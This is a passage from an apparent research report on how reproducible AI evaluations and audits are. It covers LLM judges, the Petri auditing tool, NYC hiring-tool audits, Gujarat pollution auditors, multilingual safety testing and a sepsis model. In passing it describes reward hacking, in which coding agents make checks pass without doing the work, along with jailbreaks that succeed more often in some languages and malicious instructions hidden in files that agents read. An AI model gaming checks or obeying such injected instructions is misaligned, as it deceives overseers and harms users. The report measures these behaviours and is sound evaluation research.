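Before the Korean and Singaporean test, nine members of the network had found in a 2025 exercise that marking an agent's work is itself a problem (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). In one half of the exercise, Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks about fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, some hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read, and others were innocent but easy to mishandle. Two LLM judges and human annotators then decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

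According to the human evaluators, one agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks across the languages and the other passed 23%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement with the human evaluators of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other.

Some of these disagreements were clear errors by the judges. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless. In another case, a judge recorded an "outright refusal" despite noting that the agent had started on a harmful task. Other disagreements depended on how failure was defined. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human annotators failed it because it had started, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send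 personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

In most languages the judges were more lenient than people. If the first judge had been the more lenient one every time it disagreed with people, an agent that people passed 46% of the time would have scored 69%, so a vendor could raise its score more by choosing a different judge than by improving the agent.

A simple percentage makes agreement look better than it is, because two judges who guess will agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

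κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the 2025 exercise, people passed about 35% of the agents' attempts. A judge that passed the same share at random would have agreed with them on 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%, of cases. The better judge agreed on about 77%, so its kappa was roughly (0.77 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545), or 0.5, which is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

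The same calculation gives a much better result for the second Korean and Singaporean round. In Korea's runs, the judge and the human reviewers agreed on 95.6% of criteria. The agents met about 85% of the criteria, so chance agreement would be 74.5% and kappa about 0.83. In Singapore's runs, agreement was 99.3%. The criteria were narrower than in the 2025 exercise. For example, the judge had to decide whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether the agent had behaved safely. But a single disputed criterion rules out full agreement on a run, and in Singapore the judge and reviewers fully agreed on only 91.7% of runs.

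Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two judges, to missing scores and to scales on which 8 is closer to 9 than to 2:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> ÷ *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is how much the judges actually disagree, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is how much we would expect them to disagree if someone shuffled their scores among the cases. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

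### An AI auditor that changes the result

Petri, an open-source auditing tool, uses AI for the whole audit. One LLM, the auditor, invents a situation, plays the users and the software in it, and tries to provoke a particular kind of bad behaviour from the model under test. Another LLM reads the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measures how audit scores change with the auditor and the material it receives. One of the behaviours tested was reward hacking, in which a coding agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work. The table gives the average scores of one model, Grok 4.5, over 20 audits in each case, all scored by the same three LLMs.

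| Extra material for the auditor | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| A real codebase, for inspiration | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Transcripts of Grok 4.5 on a related benchmark | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The same model scored from 1.3 to 9.1. The transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which describes how models cheat on impossible tasks. The abstract alone produced most of the increase. In a differently worded version of the scenario, the transcripts made no clear difference.

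An auditor with the abstract may have been better at its job of finding bad behaviour, so a higher score isn't necessarily less accurate. A low score would then mean that this auditor didn't find much, which is useful to a developer who wants to fix faults but is a poor basis for comparing two models. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash was clearly more willing than Grok 4.5 to endorse a faulty code change under pressure from a user, scoring 5.7 against Grok's 3.4. When the auditor had the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0, so the original gap disappeared and the order reversed, though the new gap is small enough to be chance.

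The three judges agreed moderately well on behaviour, with an alpha between 0.63 and 0.75 depending on the kind of behaviour. By Krippendorff's rule, that supports tentative conclusions at best. Alpha for the scenarios' realism was 0.15 or less. Slater and colleagues explain that most realism scores lay in a narrow band. This makes the expected disagreement *D*<sub>e</sub> tiny, so even one-point differences are enough to bring alpha close to zero. The judges agreed that the scenarios were fairly realistic, but their scores cannot be used to identify the most realistic one.

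The choice of judges also matters. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the audits in much the same order, with correlations of about 0.9, while MiniMax M2.5 agreed less with either. A panel without MiniMax would have looked far more reliable. It might also have been less accurate, but there is no way to check because no people scored the audits.

### When every run agrees

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already sorted the same questions for a research project, so she could compare the model's labels with theirs. She ran one set-up five times at a temperature of zero, without changing anything. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and 65 questions changed topic at least once. These figures measure repeatability, which is very good by the standards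 of the agent tests.

She then compared eight set-ups that a public body might reasonably choose, varying features such as whether the prompt included examples and whether the model used step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up, so two departments could report similar accuracy and still disagree about many individual cases.

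All eight set-ups gave the same label on 908 questions, but the human coders had chosen another topic for 191 of these (21%), so agreement between testers does not establish that a label is correct. The set-ups all used the same model and probably shared its tendencies, which made eight matching answers much weaker evidence than eight independent opinions would have been.

The human label isn't always right either. In 2006, an MP asked the prime minister to support women facing violence at home and described a refuge in financial trouble. The human coders filed the question under law and crime, while three of the set-ups chose social welfare, and both labels are defensible. The 191 cases therefore don't show that the model was wrong.

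An assessor can raise a score by dropping every question on which different set-ups disagree. When Yorke did this, the accuracy of her default set-up rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. A vendor that left out "ambiguous" CVs before testing its screening tool would raise its score in the same way.

How much disagreement people can tolerate depends on how they will use the results. The same five topics were the largest in all eight set-ups, so a journalist wanting a rough picture of what Parliament discusses could have used any set-up. The two largest topics swapped places in three set-ups, which would matter to someone ranking them. The experiment covers one model and one task, and the five repeated runs took place months after the others, so some of the differences between set-ups may come from changes OpenAI made in the meantime.

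### What testers can do about it

After the 2024 pilot, the institutes discussed registering their experiments in advance. Testers would write down the model version, prompts, parsing rules, length limits and scoring before they ran anything. Two laboratories could then spot differences in their methods before those differences affected the results. Registering a prompt would also make it harder for a tester to try ten and report the one that suited the client. But registration doesn't ensure that the method is good, and it would not by itself have stopped anyone from registering a faulty parser.

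Sharing code and logs solved the GSM8K puzzle. Logs are especially useful because another team can score them again without paying to run the model, but someone has to keep them. Yorke ran 17 set-ups but could analyse only eight, because the cloud storage with the raw outputs had been wiped.

Shared code also spreads mistakes. In the other half of the 2025 exercise, agents attempted hacking puzzles from public benchmarks. Seah and colleagues found that the instructions for one puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which made four of one agent's ten attempts fail. Every laboratory that used this copy of the puzzle would have had the same problem, so their results might have matched despite the error. It seems best for laboratories to write their own code first, compare results, and then exchange code and logs to explain any gap.

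Repeated runs reduce the effect of a model's randomness on its results. In the hacking tests, one model made ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles and solved 45 of them on some attempts but not others. A single attempt at any of those 45 would have been weak evidence of how well the model could solve it. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and barely changed after that.

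But repetition can't remove differences between laboratories. In the ISO 5725 model, the variance of a laboratory's average over *k* runs is

σ<sub>L</sub>² + σ<sub>r</sub>² ÷ *k*

In the invented CV-screening example, the standard deviation is 0.04 between laboratories and 0.03 between runs, which gives a single run a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging ten runs at the same laboratory reduces this to 0.041, and no number of further runs there would bring it below 0.04. Paying two laboratories for five runs each would be better, because averaging their results also reduces the variation between laboratories, bringing the standard deviation down to about 0.03.

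The rules don't yet require much repeat testing. Yorke read 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found no common statistic for reporting how often a system's answers to the same prompt change. British audit offices do recommend running the same prompt several times, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently.

Testers can also report a range in place of a single score. For Llama on SQuAD 2.0, "73 to 83, depending on the prompt" is more honest than any of the three figures alone. It also tells an authority with a pass mark of 80 that it needs to decide which prompt it has in mind. To find out which settings matter, Seah and colleagues suggest trying a few on a small number of tasks before the full test. In their hacking tests, changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on success, while a higher temperature made one of the two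 models worse. (The statistical analysis identifies it as Model E, but the list of key findings names Model F, apparently by mistake.)

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

A test with nine participants may still contain only one measurement. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published records of the network's three joint exercises and noted what each of the ten member institutes had done. In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. In the fraud and leakage tests of 2025, the other countries mostly translated tasks and marked the results, while Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform. (It had also run all the tests in an earlier exercise on languages.)

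France and South Korea ran variations of the fraud and leakage tests, and Australia and the EU's AI Office ran some of the hacking tests. The public record of the three exercises contains no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Besides translating, Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework.

Dividing the work like this makes sense, because Singapore has computers but few native speakers of Kiswahili, and nine complete sets of runs would have been expensive. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada lacked the means to run models or had agreed to do something else. Canada is rich, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

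This division of work is, however, a serious weakness for replication. Singapore's low score on GSM8K came to light because two other institutes had run the same test. If a similar fault had affected its main runs in 2025, the annotators in the other countries would have marked faulty transcripts, and their agreement would not have revealed the fault. The number of institutes that independently ran a test is therefore a better measure of replication than the number of countries named on the cover.

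Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Leading matters mainly because it affects whose concerns the tests reflect, and Kenya's tasks brought in risks that the others might have missed. Direct access matters more for checking results, and two or three independent runs would be enough. The second Korean and Singaporean round is the best example so far, with each institute writing half of the scenarios and running all of them. Participants would also need permission to keep using the tests afterwards. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun or reuse the tasks and tools it helped to build.

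## Do auditors reach sound and consistent findings?

Laboratories that run the same test can exchange logs and work out why their scores differ. An auditor's conclusion is harder to check because it rests largely on judgement. One auditor might accept the CV tool vendor's written promise to test every release, while another asks for the test records. To measure how often auditors disagree, researchers need several auditors to assess the same system independently. Neither Singapore's pilot nor Autischer and colleagues did this.

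### Two assessors and thirty ratings

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) tested on a very small scale whether assessors reach consistent findings. In their method, an assessor looks at a fixed list of files and scores each of a project's security controls from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Software then uses the scores to estimate how feasible 54 kinds of attack would be. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in frozen copies of KServe and vLLM, two open-source projects that developers use to run AI models.

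The assessors gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) and came within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41 when every disagreement counted equally. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.58 with linear weights, which count a two-level gap twice as much as a one-level gap, and 0.73 with quadratic weights, which count it four times as much. Reporting only the quadratic figure could obscure the fact that the assessors disagreed in 12 of the 30 cases.

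Half of the matching scores were zeros, and it is easier to agree that a file is missing than to agree on the quality of one that exists. In the 21 cases where at least one assessor found something to credit, the two gave the same score only nine times. They differed most on KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one scored 0 and the other 2. Huang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to documents that describe a practice without showing that anyone enforces it. Neither assessor was consistently stricter, since one gave the higher score in seven cases and the other in five.

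With only 30 ratings, the 60% agreement rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 42% and 78%. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the ratings as independent when they all came from the same two assessors and two projects. The assessors agreed on 73% of the controls for vLLM but only 47% for KServe. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 ratings from many pairs of assessors.

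The experiment also can't show which assessor was right. After comparing scores, the two re-examined the files together and kept the lower score where the evidence was still ambiguous. That rule is sensible for security, but the cautious score it produces isn't necessarily correct. Auditors who have to choose their own evidence and interview staff would probably agree less often than these two did.

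Auditors who give identical scores can still reach different verdicts if they combine the scores differently. Under the original rule, the five projects in the wider study had risk totals from 198 to 324, the worst possible. Under a stricter rule, in which a strong control could not make up for a weak one, all five got 324. Only an auditor using the original rule would have told a buyer that KServe was much safer than the worst project.

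### What New York's employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves the auditor less to judge, since the main task is to calculate impact ratios. The audit must cover sex, race and combinations of the two, such as Black women, and state how many people it left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer then posts a summary on its website, with the date it first used the tool. The law doesn't require the employer to achieve any particular ratio or act on a bad one.

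For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries because the city kept no public collection. Between July 2023, when the law took effect, and early November 2024, they found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors rather than employers. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each tool and job separately. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, had found only 13 reports. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although according to an industry report over 98% of those companies used software to manage job applications.

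Many of the others may have had no duty to publish. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. For example, the rules would apply if an employer gave the CV tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. If the employer changed the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the rules would no longer apply, though a low score would hurt an applicant almost as much. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, confirms that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role.

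Outsiders can't see these weights, so they can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or breaking the law. The 2024 study called this "null compliance". An employer that receives a poor audit could also give the tool less weight and publish nothing, so the published ratios may well be better than typical ones.

### Why the published ratios are hard to compare

The published impact ratios look better when counted individually than when counted by audit. In the 13 reports from the earlier search, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. That is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which US regulators treat a lower ratio as evidence of possible discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios. The earlier reports had about 30 each, and if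 4% of ratios fall below 0.8 independently of each other, about seven in ten reports will contain at least one. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

Readers may also learn little about an employer from the ratio it publishes. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies probably published results from the same analyses of tools by HireVue, a vendor of hiring software. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but it hides the effect of each employer's cut-off score.

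If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one of these audits used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores give every group nearly the same result, so an audit based on them reveals nothing about the tool.

Auditors also disagreed about the formula. They should divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors had different views on which groups could serve as the comparator. For example, if a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an auditor who divides by the highest rate gets 0.70 for Black applicants. An auditor who thinks the small group shouldn't be the comparator divides by 50% and gets 0.84. The first ratio is below the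 four-fifths threshold and the second is above it.

The largest problem is missing data, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of audits the auditor lacked this information for some applicants, and in several for far more than half of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

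*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all *x* people belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose the CV tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 130 of 500 women, and another 200 applicants don't state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.26 ÷ 0.30, or 0.87. The women's true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 47%, so if the men's rate stays at 30%, the ratio could be from 0.62 to 1.57.

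By this method, 70% of the ratios with usable data could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups as the known applicants were, the share fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work by reporting how the tool treated the people with no recorded group. In the example, if the tool selected 50 of those 200 people, the women's selection rate must lie between 20% and 33%.

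Some gaps have simpler causes, such as incomplete or inaccurate reporting. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the tool was first used, which the law requires. In 62%, they could not find the job it was used for. Some auditors published selection rates that did not match the counts in the same table. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether results changed between 2023 and 2024 because of the tool, the applicants or the auditor. Employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous one, overwriting it.

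### Two reviews of the same audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checks whether employers comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

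This is the clearest case of two reviewers disagreeing about the same New York documents, but the disagreement may reflect carelessness more than honest differences in judgement. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it or consult the city's technology office. The Comptroller's 17 findings are also only "potential" violations, so the true number of violations could be lower.

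The department mostly waited for complaints, and few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of them. The department agreed to most of the recommendations and promised written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among the department's early priorities. The Comptroller's figures cover the law's first two years, so they may not hold for 2026. Better enforcement should at least fill in missing dates and correct faulty tables, but it can't require data specific to one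 employer, because the law allows pooling.

### What auditors say about their work

Before 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed firms that carried out New York's audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the interviews, auditors had serious trouble getting the data they needed. They also feared that the law left so much to interpretation that dishonest firms could pick whichever data gave the best result. The audits published since then partly support this fear, because auditors made very different choices, but the documents don't show whether anyone chose dishonestly.

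Auditors were little better equipped by 2025. In a review of earlier research, *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) found that AI auditors still lacked the established tools, metrics and procedures of financial auditors. Developers often treated documentation as optional and time-consuming, which left auditors without records of where data came from or who had labelled it. ISO/IEC 42006 and the British consortium have come since, but neither changes what an auditor in New York must know or can demand to see.

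Verma and colleagues also write that outsiders tend to distrust companies' internal audits, while expecting external audits to be objective. But most external auditors depend on the companies they assess for their income, even under New York's independence rules, because the vendor or the employer pays the audit fee. An auditor who reports embarrassing ratios may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. One firm in Gerchick and colleagues' sample declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. The firm may have been lenient, or vendors may not have published the audits their tools failed.

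### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors' honesty comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

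The system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Each audit team needed qualified members and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the firm's certificate for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

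The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory could not choose another.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
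3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when or where they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

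Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system, where the auditors had not been told to expect checks. The table compares the two groups at that point. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they come from the researchers' statistical model.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the legal limit: old system | 85% | 56% |
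| All pollutants, within the legal limit: new system | 67% | 62% |
| Airborne particles, just below the limit: old system | 73% | 19% |
| Airborne particles, just below the limit: new system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%. The readings for airborne particles suggest that the auditors had cheated by reporting figures between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Some of this continued under the new system.

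Several firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the central fund paid it than where the factory did. So the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system had also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

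Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of higher pay or back-checks. They found some evidence, though not from randomisation, that the accuracy bonus itself helped. About 30% of factories in each group filed no report in a given year, but adjusting for this made little difference to the main result.

### Would it work for AI?

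The incentives are similar when a vendor hires its own auditor. The vendor wants a favorable report at a low price, and the auditor has reason to provide one in order to be hired again. The temptation is probably greatest where a number decides the outcome, as the pollution limit did in Gujarat. New York has no legal pass mark, but the four-fifths rule gives auditors and vendors an obvious target.

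Back-checking the calculations in an AI audit should be easier than back-checking a factory's emissions readings. A second auditor can't measure the same emissions again after they have dispersed, but an AI vendor can keep the tested release and the decision records, so a second auditor can recalculate the ratios from exactly the same data. A back-checker would quickly have noticed scores that came from a random number generator.

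Bonuses for accuracy make sense only once assessors can agree on what is accurate, which is harder for judgements than for measurements. The Gujarat engineers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large and systematic gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. Huang and colleagues' two assessors had no client to please and still differed on 40% of their ratings. If AI auditors' pay depended on matching a back-checker, honest auditors would lose money by chance, and the sensible strategy would be to guess what the back-checker would write.

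The effect of an accurate audit also depends on the regulator. Gujarat's regulator could close factories, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants, so an accurate report was a real threat to a polluter. New York can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day for breaking the audit rules, but a low impact ratio does not itself break them. An accurate audit there might change little unless the city's human rights commission, which enforces its discrimination law, used it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

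### Choosing a remedy

Certifying auditors should reduce honest mistakes, such as selection rates that don't match the counts, so the British plan to certify individual professionals first could help. But Gujarat's auditors falsified readings even though they were certified and had to rotate between clients, which suggests that certification is a weak defence against auditors who have a reason to falsify results.

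Accreditation achieves more if the accreditation body repeats some of the auditors' work, for example by recalculating a few impact ratios each year. These checks could catch both incompetence and fraud, and the threat of losing accreditation would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from their clients. A body that only read auditors' procedures would have found little wrong in Gujarat, where the written rules were strict.

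Random assignment deals with the conflict of interest most directly, but it needs a law, a central fund and enough interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat experiment had between 34 and 42 firms. Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditors behind New York's published audits, and three of those produced 56% of the reports. That may be enough for a standard calculation, but it would not be enough for red teaming or access to a model's internals, where an auditor picked at random might lack the skills and a vendor would worry more about showing its secrets to a stranger. A regulator could instead draw at random from a short list of auditors qualified for the system.

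Publishing audits is inexpensive and has already let outsiders find random scores and impossible ratios that they would have missed if the audits had been private. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, in a standard machine-readable format with a version number, and that the agency keep earlier versions. They also recommend that auditors publish the uncertainty caused by missing data. These changes would make ratios much easier to compare, although a vendor could still look for a lenient auditor.

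Re-audits look like the best place to start, because they can uncover errors and dishonesty without changing who hires the auditor. Where an audit depends on judgement, a second auditor could work without seeing the first one's conclusions, and the regulator could publish how often such pairs agree before it penalises disagreement. Where the audit is a calculation, the regulator could penalise false figures straight away. Repeating a fifth of the 116 audits that New York's employers and vendors published in the first 16 months would have meant only about 23 recalculations.

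## Does a result hold in another language, setting or version?

A re-audit can confirm that a CV tool's impact ratio was correct for the people who applied to one New York employer in one year, but it can't show how the tool would treat applicants in Singapore.

A test score is an estimate of an average:

score = Σ *P*(*x*) × *A*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *x* is a case, such as a CV, and *P*(*x*) is the share of such cases among all those the system handles. The system's output is *f*(*x*), and *A* is 1 if that output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Laboratories that repeat each other's tests keep *P*, *f* and *A* the same. A new population or language changes *P*, a new legal or cultural setting can change *A*, and an update changes *f*.

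Suppose the CV tool finds 90% of suitable applicants who write in English but only 70% of those who write in Malay. If 2% of suitable applicants write in Malay, the tool finds 89.6% overall. If half of them do, the same software finds only 80%.

### The same prompts in ten languages

The members of the international network of AI institutes compared their scores for Llama in 2024, then tested in early 2025 whether safety results carry over between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

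The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from existing English and Japanese test sets. A complete set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Singapore's institute used the prompts to test two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. An LLM judged whether each answer was acceptable, then speakers of the language checked its judgments and overruled those they disagreed with.

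On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly worse than in English for most languages, including widely used ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

These averages can hide larger differences. In French, the overall gap from English was about one percentage point, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy questions. That set had only 36 prompts, so the French advantage comes from two or three answers. In the Japanese institute's tests, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. In the Korean tests, 98 jailbreaks failed in English but worked in Korean, while 29 did the reverse. A vendor that had tested its CV tool against hidden instructions in English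 would therefore have little idea how well it resisted them in Korean.

The models also didn't always answer in the language of the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin, so its "Cantonese" score mostly measures its answers in other languages.

### A judge that works in English

The LLM judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less. These percentages probably combine disagreements about whether an answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. In French, the overall figure was 8.3%, but the judge and the human annotator agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

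The Japanese institute published enough detail to separate the two for 800 answers. The judge and the annotators labelled 218 of them (27%) differently, but in 159 of those cases they disagreed only about whether an acceptable answer was a refusal. In the other 59, the judge accepted an answer that the annotators considered unacceptable. It never rejected an answer that they accepted. The annotators rejected 111 answers, so the judge missed more than half of these. For one model, the judge accepted 90% of answers and the annotators accepted 80%, so an authority with a pass mark of 85% would pass the model on the judge's labels and fail it on the annotators'.

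Many of the judge's mistakes involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Others came from differences in manners. Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal impolite, so the models often explained themselves before refusing, and the judge overlooked refusals that didn't come at the start. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise, the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until experts reviewed them. An assessor who validated a judge only in English could therefore miss a real gap between languages.

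The exercise is better evidence that such gaps exist than of their exact size. The results come from a single run in each language, although repeated trial runs in English and Japanese were consistent. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had one. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so their true rate of disagreement with the judge could be higher. The Canadian institute translated only part of the material into Cantonese and Farsi, which makes the scores in those languages hard to compare with the rest.

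### When the law changes the right answer

The Canadian institute wrote its Cantonese prompts in the Hong Kong dialect but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about violating copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. His copyright expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, 50 years after his death, so a model would have done nothing wrong by helping someone copy the poem there, and refusing would have been unhelpful.

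In Britain, copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, so the poem remains protected until the end of 2035. The same answer to the same prompt can therefore be acceptable in Toronto but not in London. Rerunning the test would not reveal the problem, because every laboratory using the same answer key would get the same wrong result.

Tests of hiring tools have this problem too. A nurse who trained in Manila may be allowed to work straight away in one country but need another exam in a second. If an assessor labelled her CV "suitable" under the first country's rules, a tool that correctly rejected it under the second country's rules would be marked wrong.

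Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. This makes a test more valid locally but less comparable between countries, because the institutes would no longer ask the same questions. A quicker first step would be to label each item with the law it assumes, such as "copyright lasts for 70 years after death". A local expert could then remove or re-mark the items that don't apply. Reviewing 699 prompts at two minutes each would take about three working days.

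### One sepsis model in four health systems

Results can fail to transfer even within one country and one language. In 2018 Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

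Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model from three sites. An independent validation in 2021, and several after it, found the model much less accurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model and reports 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which may partly explain the differences, since a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

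Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
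|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model must raise an alert to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that caused no alert | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Visits with an alert that did involve sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

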